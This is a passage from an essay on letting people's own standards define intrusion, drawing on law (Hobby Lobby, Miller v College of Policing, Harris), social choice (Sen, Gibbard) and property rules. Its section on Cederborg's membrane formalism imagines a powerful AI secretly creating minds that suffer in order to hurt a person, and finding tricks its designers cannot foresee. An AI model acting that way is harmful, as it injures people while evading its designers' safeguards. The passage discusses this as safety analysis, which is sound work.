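Defenders of the decision reply that other parts of the test limit which claims succeed. Judges still decide whether a belief is sincere and religious, how heavy the penalty is, and whether the government could achieve its aim in another way. The Court decided *Hobby Lobby* on the last of these questions. The government had already arranged for the insurers of religious non-profits to pay for contraception separately, and the majority saw no reason why it couldn't do the same for the Greens' employees.

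But some of those non-profits objected to that arrangement too. They had to give notice of their objection, and they believed that doing so made them complicit in the coverage that followed. Eight federal appeals courts found no substantial burden, and one disagreed. The eight generally reasoned that federal law, not the notice, required insurers to provide the coverage. Believers have no special authority over how a regulation works, even if nobody may correct them about what their faith forbids. The Supreme Court sent the cases back in 2016 without deciding whether the burden was substantial.

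The defenders' reply is therefore only partly convincing. Lee's case shows that the government's interests can defeat an honest objection. But in the non-profits' cases, the objectors also objected to the alternative that was supposed to let the government accommodate their first objection without sacrificing its interests. Most of the judges who faced this took back some control over what counts as a burden.

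### What German courts count as religion

German courts keep more of that control from the start. Gärditz explains in *Religionsfreiheit* that people first decide what counts as religious for them, based on how they understand themselves, but that the final decision rests with state law. The Constitutional Court laid the foundation for this approach in 1968, when a rag dealer complained that a Catholic youth group was collecting old clothes for charity and promoting the collection from the pulpit. The court ruled for the youth group, giving weight to the church's own view that charity was part of practising its faith, even though an outsider might see the collection as competition in the rag trade.

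The court earlier protected religion only within the moral views that modern civilised peoples shared, which was close to a common standard. It later abandoned this approach. Gärditz approves of the change because a new or provocative faith is most likely to need protection.

But claiming to be religious isn't enough. In a 1991 case about the Bahá'í, the court said that a community must really be a religion in its content and outward appearance. That lets judges exclude what Gärditz calls mere commerce with a coat of religious paint. Believers may also have to explain their convictions. In 2002 a Muslim butcher wanted an exemption from the rule that animals must be stunned before slaughter. A lower court had refused, reasoning that Islam as a whole doesn't forbid meat from stunned animals. The Constitutional Court held that the test was the convictions of the butcher's and his customers'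 own group, provided they explained them in a way others could follow. Like *Thomas*, this protects a minority within a religion, but the test might have been harder for Thomas himself, who struggled to put his belief into words.

A claimant can lose even when the court accepts what he says he believes. On the prevailing view, German law can limit religious freedom only to protect other interests that the constitution protects. Parliament added animal welfare to the constitution a few months after the butcher won, which gave his opponents such an interest to cite, but a federal court still upheld an exemption for him in 2006.

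German law also limits what people can object to. In its 1995 decision on crucifixes in Bavarian classrooms, the Constitutional Court said that nobody in a society with many faiths has a right to be spared other people's religious symbols. An atheist therefore can't have a roadside shrine removed, however offensive he finds it. The court treated the classroom differently because the state had made pupils learn under the cross and given them no way to avoid it.

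### Any incident perceived to be racist

In April 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old, in south-east London. The police investigation failed, and several officers refused to accept that the attack had been purely racist. In 1999 a public inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson, a retired judge, recommended that the police define a racist incident as any incident "perceived to be racist by the victim or any other person", and that they record and investigate such incidents whether or not they were crimes.

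The reason was distrust of police judgement. According to the Court of Appeal in *Harry Miller v The College of Policing* (2021), the aim was to take the decision away from individual officers and put the complainant's perception at the centre. An officer who didn't believe the motive was racist could no longer leave that motive out of the record.

This resembles the own-standard rule, but differs in two ways. A bystander's perception counted as much as the victim's, even if the victim saw nothing racist, and the perception was about the actor's motive. Mira is the best authority on how a hand on her arm feels, but not on why her colleague put it there. Victims may recognise hostility that an officer would miss, because they have experienced it before, but they can also be wrong.

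Police chiefs adopted the definition in 2000 and later extended it to religion, disability, sexual orientation and transgender identity. By 2014 the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, was telling forces in its national guidance to record a "non-crime hate incident" whether or not there was any evidence of hate. Officers were not to challenge the complainant's perception directly. The guidance defined hostility to include "unfriendliness" and "dislike". It made exceptions for some politically motivated reports and for malicious complaints, particularly against public figures. Forces typically kept the records for at least six years, and a chief officer could disclose one to an employer checking on someone applying to be a teacher or carer.

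### Thirty-one tweets

Harry Miller, a former police officer, posted 31 tweets about transgender issues between November 2018 and January 2019, while the government was considering changes to gender recognition law. A transgender woman, whom the courts called Mrs B, read them after a friend pointed them out. She told Humberside Police that Miller had designed them to cause deep offence and show his hatred for transgender people.

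The police recorded a hate incident on the complainant's word. Their report called her the "victim" and Miller the "suspect", although nobody thought he had committed a crime. An officer went to his workplace and then told him by telephone, "I need to check your thinking." In 2020 the High Court found that the police had interfered disproportionately with Miller's freedom of expression. But it upheld the guidance on recording such incidents, partly because it thought officers could use common sense and decline to record an irrational complaint.

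The Court of Appeal disagreed about the guidance. It found no such discretion in the text, and pointed out that adding one would undermine the reason for recording perceptions. Without that discretion, police had to record what the court called "non-crime non-hate incidents". People who knew this might keep quiet about a matter of public controversy. The court accepted that the records served legitimate purposes, such as spotting tensions before they turned violent, but held that the police could achieve them by less intrusive means.

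The volume of reports had also changed what a record meant. A complainant's perception was supposed to prompt an investigation, and Macpherson wanted officers to investigate non-crimes with the same commitment as crimes. By the time of the case, one MP had received about 25,000 abusive messages in two months, and police could not possibly look into everything people reported. The court thought it reasonable to suppose that most non-crime reports would go uninvestigated. Often the complainant's perception stayed on file beside someone's name without the police looking into it.

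The court asked for more safeguards but did not say that recording perceptions is unlawful in itself. The case involved political speech, which human rights law protects strongly. The court's reasoning has less force against a private note that a man keeps shouting at the disabled woman next door.

### What replaced the old records

A statutory code added safeguards in June 2023. Police could record a non-crime hate incident only if they judged the complainant's perception reasonable, and could normally record the name of the person complained about only if there was a real risk of significant harm or a future crime. The College of Policing's *Responding to hate* (2020, updated 2023) gives the example of a believer offended by an online post that interprets their religion differently. The police log the complaint, find no hostility, and delete the name of the person who wrote the post.

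Critics wanted further changes. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police, objected in Policy Exchange's *Non Crime Hate Incidents* that a subjective test produced inconsistent outcomes, and he wanted Parliament to decide what police should record. The Metropolitan Police stopped investigating non-crime hate incidents in October 2025 (Reynolds, 2025, *Review says non-crime hate incidents should not be recorded by police*).

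On 31 March 2026 the government accepted a review by police leaders that recommended scrapping the category. Under the plans in the College of Policing's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026), specially trained staff will assess whether each report serves a genuine policing purpose, such as preventing crime. Police will no longer label anyone a victim or suspect in incident records. The government amended the Crime and Policing Bill to revoke the 2023 code, and the bill became law on 29 April. Police will still note hostility in some records of anti-social behaviour, as a "prejudice qualifier". The policing minister aimed to have the whole system in place by the end of 2026, according to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Minister of State for Policing and Crime* (2026).

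The College says that the principles of the Lawrence inquiry "remain unchanged". That is hard to accept in full, because the new system returns to the police a decision that Macpherson deliberately took from them. Trained staff may well judge better than the officers of 1993 did, and the College wants the police inspectorate to check. But if staff wrongly dismiss a report, the complainant is in much the position Macpherson was trying to prevent.

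### Harassment needs both views

Harassment law combines the victim's view with an outsider's. Under section 26 of the UK Equality Act 2010, harassment is unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as race, sex or disability that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment for them. When judging the effect, a tribunal must take into account the person's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

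The Act doesn't say how to combine these. The Court of Appeal explained in *Pemberton v Inwood* (2018) that conduct has the effect only if the claimant perceived it that way and it was reasonable to do so. An act must therefore pass both the claimant's threshold and the common one, the same test German judges applied to the core of private life in the diary case. Someone who enjoys an office's crude jokes has no claim based on their effect, and neither does someone who unreasonably takes offence at them.

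The law treats conduct more strictly when its purpose is to violate someone's dignity, because the reasonableness test applies only to effects. A manager who knows that an employee is unusually sensitive about her accent, and mocks it to humiliate her, can't escape liability by showing that most people would have laughed it off.

American law reached a similar combination in *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993). Teresa Harris managed part of an equipment rental company in Tennessee. Its president insulted her for being a woman, asked female employees to take coins from his front trouser pocket, and suggested in front of others that he and Harris go to a hotel to negotiate her raise. When she complained, he said he had been joking and promised to stop, but he soon started again and she quit. The lower courts ruled against her because his behaviour had not seriously damaged her psychological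 health.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that a victim need not have a nervous breakdown before her work environment counts as hostile. It is hostile if she finds it so and a reasonable person would too. Her perception matters because conduct that never bothered her has not changed her working conditions. The reasonable-person test keeps the law from punishing every remark that someone dislikes.

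Adding the reasonable person still doesn't produce a precise threshold. Scalia, who joined the decision, remarked that "abusive" was vague and that adding "objectively" made it no clearer, but he knew of no better test. People can also disagree about who the reasonable person is. Two years earlier, in *Ellison v. Brady*, a federal appeals court had considered a man who sent a colleague strange, insistent love letters after she turned him down. The trial judge had called this trivial. The appeals court asked how a reasonable woman would see it, since women have more cause to fear that such attention will end in violence, and let her case go ahead. This brings the common standard closer to the claimant's view but doesn't let her decide the matter herself.

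### Opening an inquiry and settling liability

The law can treat a claimant's word as enough to open an inquiry, in which the police must look for evidence or the state must give its reasons. It can also treat that word as enough to hold someone else liable without further proof.

British hate crime law treats recording an allegation separately from punishing it. If a victim says an assault was racist, the police flag it as a hate crime without demanding evidence. The College of Policing's guidance says that accepting the victim's perception does not judge anyone, and it tells officers to look for material that could prove the motive. An offender gets a longer sentence for hostility only if the prosecution proves the hostility to the criminal standard. The Court of Appeal compared this favourably with the handling of non-crime incidents in Miller's case, where no later stage tested what Mrs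 B had said.

*Thomas* fits the same pattern. The Court took Thomas at his word, so Indiana had to justify itself, and it lost because its justification was poor. Harris's perception was necessary for her claim but not enough to win it. Across these areas, the practice of taking the claimant's word has lasted best where someone else had to prove or justify something afterwards.

Opening an inquiry still burdens the other side, though. A policeman came to Miller's workplace and there was a record in his name, and a hate crime flag normally stays on file even when investigators find nothing to support it. In *Hobby Lobby* the "inquiry" was a test so demanding that the government often fails it. Letting a claimant's word open an inquiry is fair only if doing so burdens the other party little. A system that named people as suspects before anyone had checked did not meet that condition.

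There are also cases where a person's word rightly settles liability, as when a patient refuses a blood transfusion and the surgeon gives it anyway. The patient made a decision about her own body, which the surgeon had to respect, and she told him before he acted. Mrs B gave the police her opinion of a stranger's motives after the event, and they recorded it before he could respond. The law can treat the patient's word as final without doing the same for Mrs B's, because only the patient was making a decision that was hers to make.

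## What if people claim too much, or their claims collide?

A patient who refuses a transfusion asks the surgeon only to leave her alone. Other claims restrict what people may do in their own homes, and it can be impossible to satisfy two such claims at once.

Suppose the neighbour counts any audible trumpet as an intrusion, and the trumpeter counts it as an intrusion if anyone keeps him from playing in his own flat. He wants to practise for 60 minutes each evening. If he plays for x minutes, the neighbour hears x minutes of trumpet and the trumpeter loses 60 − x minutes of practice. Let t<sub>n</sub> be the most trumpet the neighbour will accept and t<sub>m</sub> the most lost practice the musician will accept. Some length of practice intrudes on neither of them if and only if

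t<sub>n</sub> + t<sub>m</sub> ≥ 60.

If the neighbour accepts 25 minutes of playing and the trumpeter can give up 40, anything from 20 to 25 minutes of playing suits both. If the neighbour accepts none and the trumpeter can give up none, every possible evening intrudes on at least one of them. The own-standard rule can still classify each evening correctly, but a law that forbade all intrusion would leave the two men no lawful option.

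Compromise rewards exaggeration. Suppose a trumpeter and his neighbour must divide an hour between trumpet and quiet. The neighbour can honestly accept 25 minutes of trumpet, and the trumpeter can honestly accept 25 minutes of quiet. A mediator splits the remaining 10 minutes equally, so the trumpeter plays for 30. If the neighbour instead claims that he can accept no trumpet at all, the same method gives the trumpeter only 17½ minutes.

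Critch's measure of infiltration doesn't favour the neighbour over the trumpeter, because the music and the complaint about it both arrive through the ears. So it gives no reason to dismiss the trumpeter's claim on the ground that silence doesn't cross anyone's boundary. The two men may also agree that everyone should govern his own private sphere but disagree about whether the playing is something the trumpeter does at home or something that happens in the neighbour's bedroom. Chung (2018), in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World*, shows that as such differences in perspective grow, it can quickly become impossible to respect everyone's basic rights. *Diversity and rights* replies that properly defined rights can probably resolve these disagreements. That is plausible, but somebody has to define the rights, and the two neighbours can't each do it alone.

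### Sen's two readers

Problems can arise even when everyone claims only a say over their own private affairs. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which started a large literature. He begins with one person who wants pink walls and another whose nosy community feels strongly that he should sleep on his back. Sen argues that society should let both do as they like, whatever the majority thinks. He turns this into a very weak requirement that at least two people should each have the final say over at least one choice.

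He combined it with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better for society. He also required the method of social choice to work whatever people prefer. No method can satisfy all these conditions.

His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would rather Prude read it, because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

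| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now compare the outcomes in pairs.

- Whether Lewd reads the book is his business, and he would rather read it than leave it unread. So "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
- Whether Prude reads the book is his business, and he would rather not. So "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
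- Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. So "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

The comparisons go round in a circle, and whichever outcome society chooses, another one beats it.

Reading the book isn't a wholly private matter here because, as *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out, at most one of the two can read it. But the problem remains even when their affairs are separate. Suppose Tom and Joan live opposite each other and each may paint their own front door white or yellow. Tom wants his door to match Joan's, and Joan wants hers to differ from his. Whatever colours the doors are, either Tom or Joan wants to repaint and has the right to. Their rights therefore conflict even without the Pareto principle. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, credits this kind of result to the economist Michael Farrell and the philosopher Allan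 Gibbard.

An obvious repair is to protect a preference about your own door only if you would hold it whatever colour the other door was. Tom and Joan then lose their protection, since each cares only about how the doors compare. But the repair still fails once the Pareto principle is added, as one of Gibbard's examples shows. Mr A always prefers white for his own bedroom walls and Mr B always prefers yellow for his, but each cares more about the other man's walls. Mr A wants Mr B's walls white, and Mr B wants Mr A's walls yellow. If each paints his own walls as he likes, both would rather swap colours.

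In both the readers' case and the decorators' case, each person cares strongly about the other's private affairs. Conflict is easier to avoid when people lack such preferences. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a liberal principle that defers to one person only over options that leave everyone else equally well off, however things turn out. This principle is compatible with a Pareto principle for outcomes that involve no uncertainty, under certain conditions on how society combines people's preferences and handles doubtful probabilities.

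The own-standard rule doesn't include the Pareto principle, so its supporters could accept the conflict and let Lewd read the book. The philosopher Robert Nozick did accept it, because he thought people should exercise their rights first and society should choose only among the possibilities that remained. Sen also concluded that the Pareto principle sometimes has to give way. But a protection for Prude and Lewd is awkward to defend when it leaves both of them with an outcome they like less.

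### Gibbard's answer

In 1974 Gibbard proposed that people should be able to bargain their rights away. Prude agrees to read the book, Lewd agrees not to read it, and both get an outcome they prefer.

Gibbard's formal version requires no negotiation. A person gives up a right if using it could set off a chain of responses that leaves him no better off. Suppose society is about to have Prude read the book. He could use his right to refuse, leaving the book unread, but Lewd would then use his own right to read it, which is the worst outcome for Prude. Prude therefore waives his right, which breaks the circle, and he reads the book.

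Sen objected that under this system private rights always yield to the Pareto principle. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang replies that a right yields only when its holder cares more about something else, and that a liberal should respect that ranking. If Prude would rather keep Lewd from reading the book than avoid reading it himself, Chang argues, overruling Prude for the sake of his own freedom is paternalistic.

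This is a good defence of a bargain people actually make, but a weaker defence of a waiver that someone else calculates for them. Gibbard's system gives Mr A yellow walls and Mr B white ones, though each unconditionally dislikes his colour, and Suzumura finds this hard to accept. If the two men had signed an agreement, there would be little to object to. But a decorator who worked out that they would agree, and painted their bedrooms while they were away, would be acting without their consent, like the hairdresser who correctly guessed what his sleeping customer wanted.

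Sen pointed out that even if Lewd and Prude strike a bargain, Lewd may be unable to make sure that Prude reads the book. Howard Chang treats this as a practical obstacle that doesn't affect which outcome is better. But it matters a great deal for a rule about conduct. If Prude can change his threshold after agreeing, his promise is worth little to Lwed. If he can't, someone may have to make him keep reading after he asks to stop. The law of bodily consent generally avoids this kind of compulsion by letting people withdraw their consent.

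It is also unclear which bargains count. Economists commonly hold that governments should leave voluntary contracts alone if they don't harm anyone else, but Basu (2007) argues in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* that this principle is ill-defined, partly because it assumes we already know what "voluntary" means. Prude's agreement would be less clearly voluntary, for example, if Lewd had threatened to read the book aloud under his window every night. The economist Edi Karni also showed that people can manipulate Gibbard's system by misstating what they want.

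A small change to the rule for waiving rights can make it fail. Jerry Kelly, another economist, thought people should waive a right only if using it could leave them worse off, since ending up no better off does them no harm. Suzumura proved that no method of social choice can satisfy this version for every set of preferences. The two doors show why. If Tom repaints to match Joan, she will repaint to differ, and his door will again not match hers. He is no better off, so under Gibbard's version he waives his right. Joan waives hers for the same reason, and any combination of colours is allowed. Under Kelly's version, neither waives a right because neither ends up worse off than before, so their claims form a circle again.

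Sen's preferred solution was to restrict the Pareto principle. This solution works if at least one person doesn't want his preferences to count when they conflict with other people's choices about their own affairs. If Prude is such a person, his wish to keep the book from Lewd drops out. Prude and Lewd then no longer count as unanimous, and Lewd reads the book. Likewise, the decorators each get the walls they like. But no rule can guarantee that anyone will be willing to set aside his preferences in this way.

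None of these solutions settles the quarrel over the trumpet. Bargaining requires the parties to know who holds which right, because that determines whether the trumpeter must pay for permission to play or the neighbour must pay him to stop. The own-standard rule gives each man a claim but doesn't establish who should pay.

### Claims on what others want

Lewd wants Prude to be uncomfortable. Prude might claim that the wish itself crosses his boundary, even before Lewd acts on it. Allowing such claims between people would give them an alarming power over each other. Mira could forbid her colleagues to dislike her, and enforcing that would require someone to check their thoughts.

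Thomas Cederborg makes a similar claim about AI in *A Necessary Membrane Formalism Feature*. He imagines a powerful, autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people and applies the same rules to each of them. Everyone has a protective boundary, or membrane, that the AI never pierces. If its goals included hurting a man called Steve, it could still create minds that he cares about and make them suffer without telling him, which would change nothing inside his membrane.

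Cederborg argues that forbidding that particular trick wouldn't be enough to protect Steve, because an AI cleverer than its designers would find others that they can't imagine. The only reliable protection is to prevent the AI from wanting to hurt him, so Steve's membrane must cover the choice of which preferences about him the AI adopts. Cederborg presents this as necessary for safety but not sufficient, so its main use is to rule out designs that clearly lack it.

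The argument is persuasive for the system he describes. Its builders decide how it acquires its goals, whereas nobody decides what Mira's colleagues feel about her, so protecting Steve doesn't require anyone to police a human mind. The argument is less urgent for a system that can act only within narrow limits, because its designers are more likely to foresee what it could do. The argument also doesn't protect Steve from an AI that has no wish to hurt him but is willing to do so in pursuit of another goal.

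Cederborg says that even if everyone claims as much, the claims don't contradict each other, because they concern which preferences the AI adopts and not what happens in the world. If two people could each dictate what the AI did with a historical monument, one might want it restored and the other left in ruins, and the AI could not obey both. Extending membranes over preferences about people avoids that clash, but it also means that Steve may hate what the AI does to the monument.

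Whether Cederborg is right about this depends on what kind of say people get. Suppose a hospital AI has one kidney to allocate, and Steve and Mira both need it. If each can demand that the AI prefer them, it can't satisfy both. Vetoes over its preferences are always compatible, because the AI can satisfy them all by having no preference between the two, but then it has no reason to give the kidney to either. Vetoes could also protect the wrong person. If Steve tried to poison Mira, he could veto the AI's preference for stopping him. So his veto can't cover every preference about him. Limiting it to preferences for harming him would be more reasonable, but then someone must decide what counts as harm, and Steve may say that being stopped harms him.

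Cederborg also describes Gregg, whom no reasonable rule could satisfy. Gregg sincerely believes that any AI must punish heretics as severely as possible, and he thinks most people are heretics. He would reject a membrane that kept the AI from wanting to punish them. Gregg is a far more dangerous version of Lewd, because his strongest preference is about other people's lives.

Under a proposal of davidad's, people would negotiate only over AI actions that leave everyone at least as satisfied as if the AI didn't exist. Two people like Gregg can defeat this proposal. If each regards the other as a heretic, each finds it intolerable for a powerful AI to exist and not punish the other, but neither will accept being punished. No action satisfies both, so billions of other people have nothing left to negotiate about. Giving everyone a veto over outcomes therefore gives the most demanding people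 control over everyone else. A workable version of the own-standard rule has to disregard Gregg's claim over heretics, however sincere, because what happens to them isn't an effect on him.

### Who names the price?

Many ordinary claims concern real effects on the claimant but place a heavy burden on others. The law sometimes rejects such claims outright, as the draft rule on battery did when avoiding contact was unduly burdensome. It can also put a price on them.

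The standard account comes from two American lawyers, Calabresi and Melamed. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) combined property law and accident law in one framework, and used it to suggest remedies for pollution that earlier writers had overlooked. The law first decides who holds an entitlement, such as whether a resident may have clean air or a factory may pollute it. Then it decides how to protect that entitlement. Under a property rule, nobody may take it without paying the price its holder asks. Under a liability rule, others may take it without permission if they pay a price set by a court. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder can't sell it.

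Applied to the trumpet, this gives four possible arrangements besides an outright ban on selling.

| Who holds the entitlement | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | The trumpeter pays what the neighbour asks, or doesn't play | The trumpeter may play if he pays damages set by a court |
| The trumpeter | The neighbour pays what the trumpeter asks, or listens | The neighbour may stop him if he pays compensation set by a court |

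Suppose an evening's practice is worth £40 to the trumpeter and an evening's quiet is worth £60 to the neighbour. If the neighbour holds the entitlement under a property rule, the trumpeter won't pay enough to buy it, and the evening is quiet. If the trumpeter holds it, the neighbour can pay him between £40 and £60 to stop. The evening is still quiet, but the neighbour is poorer. If only a liability rule protects the neighbour, and the court values a quiet evening at £30 because that is what it is worth to most residents, the trumpeter will pay the £30 and play, and the neighbour will have received £30 for quiet worth £60.

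A property rule is closer to the own-standard rule, since the protected party decides how much its protection is worth and may sell it. A liability rule brings back the common standard, because a court sets the value. It fails people with unusual sensitivities, but it stops them from demanding any price they like. Suppose a builder needs permission from thirty flats to drill for one morning. The noise would cost each resident £10, or £300 in total, and the work is worth £1,000 to the builder. If any one resident can block the work, each has a reason to hold out for most of the £1,000, and the work may never happen.

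Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* gives the usual advice to use property rules when something is hard to value in advance but easy to negotiate over, and liability rules in the opposite case. The drilling calls for a liability rule. Touching a colleague calls for a property rule, because a court can hardly value Mira's discomfort and anyone can ask her permission. Under a liability rule, a rich colleague could touch her arm whenever he was willing to pay the standard fee.

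### Making people pay for their own valuation

Self-assessment combines the two rules. The owner of something declares its price, as under a property rule, but must sell to anyone who offers that price, as under a liability rule. The owner also pays tax on the declared price, so declaring too much raises the tax, while declaring too little risks a sale at a bad price.

The law professor Saul Levmore urged such systems for real estate in the early 1980s. About thirty years later, his colleague Richard Epstein wrote in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* that no active property market had tried them, even as an experiment. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl have since proposed extending them to nearly all belongings. Overcoming Bias' *Between Property and Liability* lists some attractions: officials would not have to value anything, people would have less reason to keep things they don't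 use, and developers could assemble large plots more easily. Fennell (2019), in *Property Attachments*, criticizes the scheme, which would keep everyone's possessions permanently up for sale.

A small example shows how the tax affects honesty. Something is worth 100 to its owner. One buyer will come along, whose own valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. The owner declares d and pays tax at rate r on that amount whether or not a sale follows. The buyer buys if the thing is worth at least d to him, which has a probability of (200 − d)/200. Compared with keeping the thing untaxed, the owner can expect to gain

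(d − 100) × (200 − d)/200 − rd.

The first part is the profit from a sale multiplied by its probability, and the second is the tax. Setting the slope with respect to d to zero gives (300 − 2d)/200 = r, so the best declaration is

d = 150 − 100r.

| Tax rate | Best declaration | Chance of a sale | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 25% | 0 |
| 20% | 130 | 35% | 26 |
| 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
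| 70% | 80 | 60% | 56 |

With no tax, an owner who values the thing at 100 declares 150. A quarter of the time, the buyer values it at between 100 and 150 and doesn't get it, although he values it more than the owner does. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, the owner declares the true value. Above that rate, the owner declares too little and sometimes has to sell to a buyer who values the thing less.

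In this example, the owner declares honestly when the tax rate is 50 per cent, because half of all possible buyers would pay more than £100. Adding £1 to an honest declaration brings in an extra £1 half the time but costs r pounds in tax every time, so it isn't worth doing once the tax rate, r, reaches a half. In general, the rate that makes an owner honest equals the chance that the buyer values the thing more than the owner does. If only one buyer in twenty would, the right rate is 5 per cent. An authority would have to know that chance for each owner, because a single rate for everyone would make some exaggerate and others declare too little.

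The same system could apply to noise. The neighbour would declare how much an evening's quiet was worth to him and pay tax on that amount, so exaggerating would raise his tax. The trumpeter could buy the right to play that evening at the declared price.

One objection is that the poor could then afford less protection. Suppose two tenants lose the same amount of sleep when a drummer practises. One would pay £200 for a quiet night, but the other has little to spare and would pay only £20. Both declare these amounts honestly. A drummer willing to pay £50 a night could then disturb the poorer tenant every night, but not the richer one. Sharing the tax revenue equally among the tenants would help the poorer tenant with his bills, but the drummer would probably still outbid him.

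The poorer tenant does prefer the £20 to the sleep, or he would have declared more, but he prefers it because he needs the money badly, not because the drumming hardly bothers him. The building could instead give every tenant the same number of points to spend on protection, and let the drummer bid only with points. This removes the advantage of wealth. But a tenant with migraines would still have to spend most of her points on quiet, while healthy tenants spent theirs on other things.

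The building could also give everyone the protection of the common standard free, and charge only for claims beyond it. Nobody would then have to pay to be safe from assault or to sleep at night. The charge would fall on people who need more than the common standard provides, and some of them, like the tenant with migraines, didn't choose that need. The charge is easiest to justify for claims that burden others heavily, such as silence throughout a building every evening. When Mira asks a colleague to keep his hands to himself, he loses almost nothing, so there is no good reason to charge her.

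## How can an actor find out the standard it must meet?

A colleague can easily keep his hands off Mira's arm, but first he has to know that she wants him to. He can ask her, check whether she has already posted her preference, predict her answer from her past behaviour, or fall back on a default. If he guesses wrong, he may be excused under battery law because the contact reasonably seemed welcome, but Mira has still been touched against her wishes.

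### What a question costs

Suppose an unwanted intrusion costs 100, missing out on a harmless and useful act costs 10, and a question costs 1. If p is the chance that the protected party objects, the actor's three choices have these expected costs:

| Choice | Expected cost | p = 0.5% | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100p | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| Hold back | 10(1 − p) | 9.95 | 9.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
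| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking is better than going ahead when p is above 1 per cent, and better than holding back when p is below 90 per cent. An actor who can't ask should go ahead only if p is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Asking makes sense in a wide range of cases in the example because the question is little trouble and the answer is assumed to be honest and accurate. Other questions are more intrusive. Asking a colleague whether she has a particular illness may bother her more than whatever the question was meant to prevent. The trumpeter also has little incentive to ask, because he loses his practice if he holds back, while the neighbour suffers if he plays. If he considers only his own losses, he will never ask without some other reason to, such as liability for guessing wrong.

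Questions become more burdensome with repetition. If a question imposes a burden of c, asking is the best choice only when p, the chance of objection, lies between c/100 and 1 − c/10. For a burden of 5, that range is 5 to 50 per cent. Suppose people tire, so that the second question of the day imposes a burden of 2, the third a burden of 3 and so on. The ninth is then worth asking only if the chance of objection is between 9 and 10 per cent, and the tenth is never worth asking.

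Tired people also give worse answers. If half of those who object click "allow" just to get rid of the question, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 50p, and asking is the best choice only when p is between 2 and 15 per cent. Almost all of the range where asking is no longer best lies above 15 per cent, where people probably object. In that range, a tired user is better off if the actor leaves her alone than if it asks her.

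Asking again after a refusal is different, because the actor already has its answer. If someone who doesn't want to agree has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to each request, ten requests will produce a yes about 65 per cent of the time. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would require a six-month wait after a refusal, which would make repeated asking much slower.

One answer can also cover many acts. If it settles twenty similar cases, the burden of asking is 0.05 per case, and asking is worthwhile for almost any p. That eases the overload Solove describes, but only if the cases are similar. Someone who lets an AI assistant give her address to a pharmacy may not want it to give the address to a man she met on a dating site.

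### Who has to speak up

A default determines who has to speak up. Suppose 5 per cent of people object to some act. A permissive default is then better than a restrictive one, because the average loss per person is 5 rather than 9.5. Letting people opt out improves it further. If everyone who objects opts out, at a loss of 1 each, the average loss falls to 0.05, compared with 1 for asking everybody.

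That result depends on the objectors opting out. If half of them don't know they can, or never get round to it, the average cost rises to about 2.5, and asking everybody would have been better. With these numbers, an opt-out is better than asking only if more than four in five objectors use it. A company that hides the opt-out three menus deep can't defend its default by pointing out that few people opt out.

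### Signals that machines can read

An agent can post a signal of its standard so that actors don't have to ask. The signal can be as simple as a "no junk mail" sticker on a letterbox, which takes the owner a minute to put up and lets every passing leafleter see that leaflets are unwelcome.

The web's first attempt at such a sticker, Do Not Track, failed partly because of a default setting. Do Not Track made a browser ask websites not to track the user across the internet. In 2012 Microsoft switched it on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers refused to honour it, arguing that users hadn't chosen it. They had a point, because a signal that everyone sends unless they object is weak evidence of what any particular person wants. But no law required advertisers to honour the request even from users who had chosen to send it.

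Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is a similar signal with legal backing. The browser attaches it to each page request to tell the website not to sell or share the user's personal data. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out, and about a dozen American states have a similar rule. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

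Most people have never sent an opt-out signal, because Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in setting for it when California passed its browser opt-out law in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, the law requires browser makers to include a setting that is easy to find. Users must still switch it on themselves, so the default still favours the companies that sell data.

The browser signals in the Digital Omnibus would go further, because they could express consent as well as refusal. Websites would have to respect them, with an exception for news and other media services. Refusal is easy to automate, since "no advertising cookies" means the same on every site, but consent is harder because it has to be informed, and a user can hardly give informed consent in her browser settings to a company she hasn't heard of yet.

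Websites also post signals, in a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs may fetch which pages. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon added AI programs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its list of unwanted programs. The file is only a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) warns in its 2022 technical standard for robots.txt that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". In December 2025 a federal judge in New York, ruling on a publisher's claim against OpenAI, compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, and found that ignoring it did not amount to breaking through a technical barrier under American copyright law.

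A robots.txt file can matter more in Europe. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that use. For material online, the owner can do this by machine-readable means. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act also promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt.

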